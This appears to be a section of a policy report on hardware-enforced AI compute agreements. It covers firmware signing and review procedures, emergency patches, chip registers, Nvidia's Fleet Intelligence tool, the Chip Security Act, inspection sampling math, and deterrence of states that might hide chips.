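Whoever holds the keys, the approvers need a way to make sure they understand what they are signing. Petrie and the flexHEG study make recommendations about parts of this process but don't set out a complete procedure. Their recommendations, combined with ordinary software practice, suggest the following order of steps for version 8, which the approvers in the running example sign on day 60.

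**Proposal.** A writes down what version 8 will change and why, with examples of computing jobs it should allow and jobs it should block. This exposes disagreements about what the rule means before anyone writes code, and gives testers something to check the finished firmware against.

**Source review.** Engineers from all three states read the source code and every change since version 7. They look for hidden functions and for places where the code doesn't do what the proposal says. They also learn exactly how a chip recognises a forbidden job. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone who knows this could keep altering a forbidden job until the chip accepted it. Because the checks in an open agreement can't be kept secret, they suggest improving them over time and running the new ones on old usage logs, which might reveal cheating that earlier checks missed.

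The engineers review source code, but the chip runs the binary file that a compiler produces from it. A compromised build computer could add code that isn't in the source. Each state therefore compiles the source on its own machines, and the three compare hashes of the results. The build has to be reproducible, meaning that honest builds match bit for bit. This requires all three to use the same tools and settings, and the file can't contain things that vary, such as the time of compilation. If all three used the same compromised compiler, they would get identical bad files, so they have to review the build tools too.

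Adversarial testers try to break the cap, install old firmware, reset the clock and use a false extension. They can find flaws that are hard to see in the source code, especially ones that involve the hardware. Petrie wants people from outside the chip companies to do this testing, because the companies would rather keep costs and disruption low. The testers should also run ordinary jobs, since Petrie and Aarne require that the system rarely block permitted work. All of this testing has to happen before signing, because nobody can take a signature back.

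**Signing.** Each state keeps its private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. This makes the key much harder to copy, but the device will sign the wrong file if an authorised official submits it. Two officials should therefore check that the file's hash matches their own state's build. Petrie and Aarne also recommend signatures that a quantum computer couldn't forge, partly because advances in AI might speed up quantum computing's development.

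**Publication.** The approvers put the signed firmware, its source code and the test results in the transparency log. Owners can check that they received the same version as everyone else, and a second, unreviewed version can't take effect secretly.

**Staged release.** Version 8 goes first to 1,000 chips (400 of A's, 400 of B's and 200 of C's), then to 10,000, then to the rest. This catches problems that appear only in real use, such as the crash in the hospitals' scan-reading software. But if someone finds a way around the cap during the trial, the flawed release already has three genuine signatures. To limit the damage, the approvers could sign version 8 for only the 1,000 trial chips at first, then sign it for the rest after the trial.

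Chips raise their stored minimum version last, after version 8 has worked for a while. They can then no longer return to version 7, which has a looser cap. If the trial release was flawed, the corrected release needs a higher security version number, and chips must raise their minimum to that number.

The whole procedure could easily take two months. The earliest firmware versions might last only one month, so the approvers would have to start work on each version before releasing the previous one.

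### Emergency patches

Suppose that on day 100 a researcher finds that version 8 loses its count of operations whenever a training run restarts, which lets owners exceed the cap. Two months is too long to wait for a fix. One shortcut would be to let the chip maker or a single approver sign urgent repairs.

A chip can't reliably distinguish a repair from a change to the rules. It could check that the cap was still 10^25 operations, but a patch could keep that number and make the chip count only every tenth operation, which would raise the real limit to 10^26. Anyone who can sign urgent repairs alone can therefore also change the rules without anyone else's approval.

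Keeping all three signatures and shortening the review would be safer. The engineers would read only the changed lines, which might take a day for a few dozen. All three states would still build the file themselves and compare hashes. Testers would focus on the repaired part, then run a standard set of automatic tests. The approvers could give the patch a 30-day lifetime and finish the full review in that time. If the reviewers found a hidden rule change, the patch would expire soon anyway. But the lifetime must leave enough time for a reviewed replacement, or the chips will lock.

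Some owners may want to exploit the flaw, and they won't install the patch until version 8 expires or their operating licences require it. Publishing the patch makes this problem worse at first, because anyone can compare it with version 8 and work out the flaw. Patches for ordinary software also reveal flaws, but most owners install them quickly to protect themselves. The approvers could delay publishing the details until licences required the patch. They can't keep the flaw secret from one another, though, because each has to review the repair. C could use what it learned to start a forbidden training run, and could delay the fix by refusing to sign.

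### Small changes with fewer signatures

Decisions less important than a new rule could go in the parameter file that Petrie and Aarne would let a smaller majority change within a set range. For example, version 8 could set its cap at 10^25 operations but let any two approvers move it between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The chip would reject a value outside that range, whoever signed it. All three states would have agreed to the range when they signed version 8, so C could be outvoted on the exact figure but would know the worst possible result in advance.

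The range needs fixed endpoints. If the rule instead allowed any two approvers to lower the cap by 20% at a time, five reductions would bring it down to about a third of its original value. The approvers also have to consider the values' combined effect. Halving the cap and doubling the number of required safety tests might each be reasonable, but doing both could make some research impossible. A setting that affects only one type of chip shouldn't be in the file, because two states could use it against the third.

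### Separate keys for extensions and exemptions

The approvers might sign new rules four times a year but consider exemption requests every week. If A used one key for both, it would have to keep that key available for routine work, where more people could misuse or steal it. A thief could then sign firmware as A. If A used a separate key for exemptions, someone who stole that key could sign only exemptions, and the chips would still apply the limits on length and numbers in their firmware.

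Separate keys also let an approver give different jobs to different officials. A health ministry could assess a hospital's exemption request without access to the firmware key. Extensions need a third key because they affect every chip and should require more senior approval than an exemption for one hospital. Each chip would store nine public keys instead of three and check that every document carried signatures from the right kind of key. Separate keys would not restrain a state that wanted to cheat, since it would hold all three of its own keys.

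For an exemption, it also matters which states sign. C shouldn't be able to approve a request from its own hospitals alone. If C needed one other signature, A could provide it in return for C's signature on A's own requests. Requiring signatures from both A and B would prevent this trade, but either could then refuse to sign until C gave it something in return. A single outside signature is probably more workable if every exemption is public, because B could see if A and C always approved each other's requests.

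Every extension and exemption should include a written reason. People can compare the reason with other records, even though a chip can't evaluate it. If A and B extended version 7 on day 85 "because talks on version 8 have failed", anyone could see in the log that all three had signed version 8 on day 60. The reason has to be part of the signed message so that the signers can't replace it later with a better one.

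An exemption has to end automatically on a set date because an owner can keep a cancellation message from reaching the chip. The owner then also has to ask again and explain why it still needs the exemption. Without an end date, the other states would have to notice that the need had passed and organise a campaign to end the exemption.

Military sites may not want full publication, which could reveal where their chips are or what has gone wrong with them. The public entry could give only the number of chips, the dates and a hash of the complete document. Inspectors could read the document in private and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it.

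### Rules about future rules

States might be more willing to join if the hardware itself ruled out certain future rules. For instance, the chips could reject any update that set the training cap below 10^24 operations. Petrie and Aarne explain that a specific commitment of this kind would need some code that no update could alter. This code would check each new version before installing it.

Checking a new firmware version is harder than comparing two numbers, because the version is a whole program that can keep the promised cap while changing how it counts operations. According to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a particular property of behaviour. Petrie and Aarne mention the theorem as a possible obstacle to checking AI workloads, and it also applies to firmware that checks other firmware. The designers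 could avoid the problem by letting updates change only a short list of numbers, but the approvers then couldn't repair the code that interpreted those numbers.

Many of the promises that states would most want aren't about numbers. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a promise that future rules won't advantage or disadvantage particular states, and doubt that anyone could express this precisely enough for a chip. A rule can be unfair without naming any state. Suppose a new version limits every training run to 10,000 chips. If A's chips are twice as fast as C's, A can train a model with twice as much computation in the same time.

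Rules about who approves later updates are easier to write, and the agreement would be unsafe without them. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the list of approvers or the number of signatures required. Such changes are useful for admitting a new state or replacing a lost key. But if four of five approvers can pass an ordinary update, they could use one to remove the fifth. Changes to the list should therefore need all five signatures, even if other updates need only four.

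That requirement would make a lost key impossible to replace, so it needs an exception. The rules might let four approvers replace the fifth state's key after 90 days' notice in the transparency log, unless that state objected with a message signed by the old key. But a thief who had stolen the only copy could keep objecting, so backups would still matter.

The most practical restriction on future rules may be a ratchet that only lets them become looser. A chip doesn't have to check whether a new version is looser, because making updates voluntary has nearly the same effect.

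Aarne and Petrie describe a situation in which a ratchet might make sense. A serious accident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knows how dangerous. Frontier research stops, and new chips leave the factory with a ban on all computing jobs above a moderate size. The first of these chips go to data centres that only run approved AI models. The approvers then add exceptions as they learn which other jobs are safe, and research gradually moves to the new chips. Almost all the world's chips would then be older ones without the ban, so it would be less drastic than it sounds.

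A ratchet makes mistakes in the original rules very hard to correct. If the first version has a bug that lets owners disguise one large job as several small ones, fixing it makes the rules stricter in practice, and owners who use the trick won't install the fix. The approvers also can't lower the size limit if better methods later make smaller jobs dangerous. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem, but note that older chips without flexHEG hardware would cause it anyway.

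States could also write some of these promises into law. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security, and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. Unlike a chip, a court can decide whether a rule is fair to a particular state. But a government that controls its courts could ignore such a law and still use its firmware key.

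## How auditors would find chips on superseded firmware

Once version 8 has its three signatures and version 7 has expired, auditors would still have to check that no chip is running version 7 without permission. Nvidia already collects some of the information they would need.

### What Nvidia's tool reports

Nvidia plans to require Fleet Intelligence, a tracking tool that keeps an inventory of GPUs, at some data centres outside the United States. Cloud companies would use it to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

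The tool reports firmware versions. An owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends data to a service that Nvidia runs. For each server, Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the GPUs' serial numbers, the driver version, each GPU's firmware version, the location, and the dates when the server joined and left the inventory. It also marks a firmware check as "Passed", "Failed" or "Unknown". In a technical post, Nvidia describes checking that firmware is consistent across an inventory and verifying its integrity. If every chip in a data centre ran the same superseded version, the firmware would still be consistent, so auditors would have to compare the version numbers with the current rules themselves.

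Auditors could trust reported firmware version numbers more on newer chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool collects data from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but uses cryptographic attestation only on the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On a Hopper chip, the version number comes from software on the owner's server, and the owner might be able to falsify it.

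Nvidia can also sign an inventory report, which lets anyone check that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends signing for audits. However, owners can filter a report by site, server group or tag, so an owner could presumably get a genuine signature on a list of only its compliant servers. Auditors should therefore run the query themselves, without filters.

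Even an unfiltered report leaves out servers that the owner never enrolled. Nvidia's *Inventory* shows that the owner adds each server by installing the agent and running a command. According to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*, servers that leave the inventory do stay in the reports. An auditor would want to ask about one that left the day before a visit.

Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

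Nvidia can't use the tool to stop a chip that runs old firmware. When Nvidia introduced the tool as an optional download, it said the tool could read data from GPUs but not change their settings. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require checks on exported chips. In early December 2026, Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Trump administration discussed the Act and two related bills with lawmakers in November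 without endorsing them.

The June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

That mechanism needn't be part of the chip. Infobae, an Argentine news site, says companies could use site inspections, sworn statements or a signal the chip sends when it connects. Another draft from the House Rules Committee also lists regular certifications by American companies that control the chips. It mentions firmware, software and hardware as possible ways to build a mechanism. But the main requirement is about a chip's location, so a chip in the right country would satisfy it whichever firmware version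 it ran.

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exporters to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to, but this requirement set no standard for how well chips must resist tampering. The version that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 included a duty to report diversion and directed the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

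The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is roughly $2 million a year, so exporters and their customers would presumably have to pay for most of the checking.

Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, wants to go further because it would help the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have operating licences and verify them before connecting. Such a licence could also name a minimum firmware version, as Petrie and Aarne propose, but the reported plan doesn't include this.

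### A register that starts at the factory

Auditors need a list of all 100,000 chips to know whether any are missing. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines in those factories. Registering the machines would help inspectors find an undeclared production line, whose chips would never appear on a list of finished products.

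The manufacturer could record each chip's identity and public key before shipping it. The buyer would confirm delivery, and owners would report every later sale, move, repair or destruction. Auditors could then check a simple sum:

chips made = chips in use + chips in storage or repair + chips destroyed + chips missing

The first check would take place at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If somebody had compromised a batch of 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The remaining devices would go to customers at random, so that a state that had corrupted a batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

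An agreement could do without a register if the enclosures were perfectly tamper-proof, the hardware blocked every violation, and nobody could misuse chips that lacked the hardware. Aarne and Petrie think these conditions are very unlikely to all hold when states first rely on flexHEG.

### Comparing attestations with the log

Suppose the audit takes place on day 100. C's hospitals have their exemption for 400 chips, and the log contains no extension of version 7. The auditors send a fresh nonce to every chip in the register and allow two days for a reply, so that couriers can carry messages in and out of isolated sites. They then compare each attestation with the log of updates, extensions and exemptions. The results might look like this:

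| Result | Chips | What the auditors do next |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, with the minimum version raised to 8 | 97,300 | Include them in the random sample |
| Version 7, with an exemption in the log | 400 | Check the chips' identities, location and end date |
| Version 7, with nothing in the log to allow it | 200 | Visit the site and examine the chips |
| Failed or incomplete attestation | 100 | Repeat the test, then look for a fault |
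| No reply | 2,000 | Ask the owner to produce the chips |

The 200 chips in the third row should have locked on day 90. Their clocks may be wrong, somebody may have defeated the expiry check, or the chips may be using an extension that was never logged. If the attestation includes the extension's hash, the auditors will at least know that the extension exists. But an owner who was cheating on purpose wouldn't let these chips reply, so they would be among the 2,000 in the last row.

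### Surprise visits

Attestations from registered chips can't reveal unregistered chips at the same site. Aarne and Petrie therefore want inspectors to visit randomly chosen sites, check that the registered owners still control their chips, and look for undeclared clusters.

Unannounced visits matter mainly because owners can move hardware. Rollback protection makes a last-minute switch to version 8 permanent, but an owner with two days' warning could move the chips elsewhere instead. Aarne and Petrie also suggest tamper-resistant cameras, which could show whether anyone had moved equipment between visits. The pictures would have to avoid revealing what the chips were computing.

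On site, the inspectors would choose which chips to check and query them with their own equipment. They would also need a quick way to tell which rules a firmware version contains. This is difficult on a current Nvidia GPU because the driver and the card's firmware have separate version numbers, and neither number is tied to a particular set of rules.

Car makers have a system for this under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates and has been in force since 2021. The regulation provides for an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, for example, so the steering software's identifier is an R79SWIN. Inspectors can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer has to change the identifier if an update changes the steering software enough to require a new or extended approval,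 but not if the update only affects the radio. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions that each identifier covers, with data for checking their integrity.

An AI chip could have a similar ruleset identifier, which would change only when the rules did. Auditors would still need the exact firmware version, because a bug can let owners evade a rule that is formally in force. They would also need the chip to include the identifier in its signed attestation. The regulation requires car makers to protect the identifier from unauthorised changes, but somebody who modified a car's software might leave the old identifier in place. Car makers also need approval to sell their products, so they are easier to discipline than a state hiding a data centre.

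### How many chips to examine

If someone has opened a chip's enclosure and stolen its key, the chip can run version 7 while reporting version 8. Only a physical examination would reveal this, and inspectors can't examine 100,000 chips.

Suppose a fraction q of the chips are secretly on old firmware, and the inspectors examine s chips at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − q of being honest, so the probability that all s are honest is (1 − q)^s. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

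1 − (1 − q)^s

If 1% of the chips are on old firmware, inspectors need to examine 299 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are, they need to examine 2,995. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction of chips on old firmware. The total number of chips hardly matters, so 299 would also be about right for a million chips if 1% were on old firmware.

The smaller sample is probably enough to enforce a cap on training. At the speed assumed earlier, 0.1% of the chips, or 100, would take almost eight years to reach version 8's cap of 10^25 operations. The larger sample makes more sense if the main worry is theft of a powerful model, for which one compromised chip might be enough.

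The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation in the chips they examine. If they miss half of the tampered chips, the sample for the 1% case has to double from 299 to 598. Some tests destroy the chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, destroying 299 chips would cost about $9 million, so inspectors would probably check the seals on most of them and take apart only a few.

The inspectors also have to spread the sample over all the sites. Imagine that the 100,000 chips are split equally among 50 data centres, and that all 1,000 violating chips are in one of them. A random sample of 299 chips would include some from almost every site, which means about 50 visits. To save time, the inspectors might examine about as many chips at only ten random sites, 30 at each. Their chance of catching the cheat would then be only 20%, because they would have to visit the one site with violating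 chips. If they repeated this every month at newly chosen random sites, the chance would rise to 93% over a year, as long as the cheat couldn't predict their visits and move the chips.

### Chips that owners declare lost

If all 1,000 or 2,000 violating chips are among those the owner has declared lost, the 98,000 chips that inspectors can sample all run version 8. In the formula, q is then zero, so the chance of finding a violation is zero even if the inspectors examine all 98,000.

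The 2,000 missing chips could reach version 8's cap in 145 days if they had a secret extension or a way around the expiry date, so the auditors have to judge whether an owner could plausibly have lost that many.

Hardware failures are common enough that an owner could plausibly report many chips as failed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faulty GPU memory during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100 GPUs. If all of these had been permanent failures, the annual rate would be about 9%, or 9,000 chips out of 100,000. The real rate is probably much lower, because a restart or a repair can fix many faults. Still, an owner of 100,000 chips could report 2,000 failures in a year without seeming dishonest.

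But owners can still hand over chips that have failed. If the agreement requires them to send failed chips to a trusted facility, they can't explain missing chips by pointing to a high failure rate. Inspectors could match each returned chip's serial number to the register and check that the device is complete, since an owner might keep the working parts and return only an empty enclosure.

Theft is a better excuse. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an article on the Indian news site Mangalorean, says Senator Mike Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, compared with the 2,400 obtained by the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian example. In another case, American prosecutors charged three people over billions of dollars' worth of chips, or about 33,000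 chips per billion. But Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant, Infobae reports.

These figures cover a world market, so they don't establish a normal rate of loss for one owner. But they show that criminals could take 2,000 chips without the government's help, so the auditors couldn't assume that the government was lying. They also couldn't ignore the loss, because about 800 chips running for a year would reach version 8's cap. An agreement that accepted 1% of its chips as missing would therefore leave enough computing power for a forbidden training run every year.

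### Evidence from outside the register

With no chips to examine, investigators would have to look for the people, buildings and electricity that a secret data centre needs. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to do much of this work, as they have in finding undeclared nuclear sites. Agencies could look for unexplained new buildings in satellite images, watch factories that could become data centres, and investigate possible front companies. They might also notice if several well-known AI researchers suddenly changed their habits.

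Electricity use helps auditors find large sites more than small ones. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 2,000 of them would need 1.4 megawatts plus cooling, which an ordinary factory could hide. The 10,000 chips in A's secret data centre would need at least 7 megawatts, which would be harder to hide in an office building, though a large industrial site might still cover it.

Whistleblowers could reveal a site of any size, because somebody has to install and run the chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, then awaiting a House vote, that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected from export violations and forbid employers from retaliating against them. The government would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. That deadline would be too long for a firmware agreement, because A's 10,000 hidden chips would pass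 version 8's cap after 29 days. A scheme covering violations by states would also have to protect informants from their own governments, perhaps by offering asylum, but an American law can't protect informants who never leave their country.

### Whether detection would deter a state

The two-state model that Aarne and Petrie use to weigh the rewards of cheating also helps to show how much fast detection is worth. It assumes that once one side detects a violation, it abandons the limits too, and an unrestricted race follows. In the notation of their Appendix B, the agreement is stable if

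U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

As before, U(W) is the value of winning on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1. P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the side that cheats first wins.

Audits mainly affect the last term. If the victim finds out quickly, the two sides start the race nearly level and P(W | D) is close to 50%. If the violation stays secret for a long time, P(W | D) might be 80%. At 80%, with Aarne and Petrie's example values of 1.5 for winning and 10% for catastrophe, the left side is 1.08 and cheating is worthwhile. If a better audit lowers P(W | D) to 55%, the left side falls to 0.74 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But if winning is worth 2, the same audit lowers the left side only to 0.99, which leaves almost no margin.

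The 10% figure is partly a guess. It starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind. If P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), cheating never pays, even for a state that is certain to win. When winning is worth 1.5, that takes a risk of more than 33%. (The appendix gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

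The same calculation applies to the decision to join. A state that already has an 80% chance of winning would refuse under the example values, but it would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%. Its rival could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1 to the leading state.

Real audits produce less clear evidence than audits in the model, where a state either cheats or doesn't and any detected violation ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that real behaviour lies on a scale, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in secret. Two thousand missing chips fall somewhere in between. If states treated every such case as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they always accepted that the chips had been lost, claiming such losses would become the standard way to cheat. Aarne and Petrie think that states could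 recover from a small violation that hadn't created a large lead, for example by having the offender temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. The model has only two players, so it doesn't cover two states colluding against a third.

### Penalties

The model's only penalty is the race itself. An agreement could add others, and their size would have to depend on how often audits succeed. Suppose a violation is worth G to a cheat who escapes detection, and a cheat who is caught gains nothing and pays a penalty L. If d is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

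d × L > (1 − d) × G

To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed about a nineteenth of the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, and nine times the gain if the chance is 10%. A company that trained a slightly larger model than the rules allowed could probably pay a fine that large. There might be no sanction big enough to deter a state that expected a decisive military advantage, so the agreement would have to rely on better detection in that case.

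The penalty for missing chips shouldn't depend on proving what happened to them, since that proof is usually unavailable. One option is to assume that they have run at full speed since their last attestation. Two thousand chips that disappeared 90 days ago would count as 180,000 chip-days, or 62% of version 8's cap, and the agreement could deduct this from the computing power that the responsible state may use for its own large training runs. Owners would then have a reason to guard their chips and return the wreckage of any that were destroyed. But a state that had really been robbed would lose computing power for training as well as the stolen chips, and a rival could hurt it by arranging the theft.

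If the chips need operating licences, the regulator can also stop renewing the licence of any chip that isn't at its registered location, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. This would eventually disable stolen chips too, unless the thieves had defeated the licence check.

### False alarms and confidentiality

Most alarms would probably be false. If 0.5% of compliant chips fail a check in a given month, 100,000 chips will produce about 500 false alarms. Even if another 100 chips were in violation and the check caught all of them, only a sixth of the alarms would be genuine. Repeating the check would rule out alarms caused by temporary faults, but a chip with an unusual repair might fail every time, and an inspector would have to look at it.

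The auditing software can be at fault too. According to its release notes, an early version of Nvidia's tool reported duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 chips. In another version, one undetected GPU could prevent a server from sending its first inventory. An auditor might have mistaken the first problem for a cloned chip and the second for a missing server. Owners should therefore have time to explain a result before anyone announces a violation, but the deadline has to be short. Ten days would be enough to repeat a test and send an inspector, but in that time A's 10,000 hidden chips could complete about a third of a cap-sized run.

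Owners also have reasons to limit what auditors see. Nvidia's inventory report includes network addresses, host names and map coordinates. The dashboard shows each machine's utilisation and power consumption, which might reveal when a company was training a new model. Auditors checking firmware need only the chip's identity and owner, its approximate location, its firmware and minimum version, its clock reading, and any extension or exemption it relies on. The military would object to giving rivals even this information about every site.

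An owner could disclose less by using a hash tree, the structure used in transparency logs. It would put the details of all its chips into the tree and give the auditors only the root hash and the number of entries. The auditors would check that number against the factory register and then choose 299 entries at random. The owner would reveal those entries, each with a proof that it belongs to the tree. The root hash would prevent the owner from changing entries after learning which ones the auditors had picked. For a list of 100,000 chips, each proof would need at most 17 hashes, and the other 99,701 entries would stay private. The auditors would still have to visit the sites of the chosen chips.
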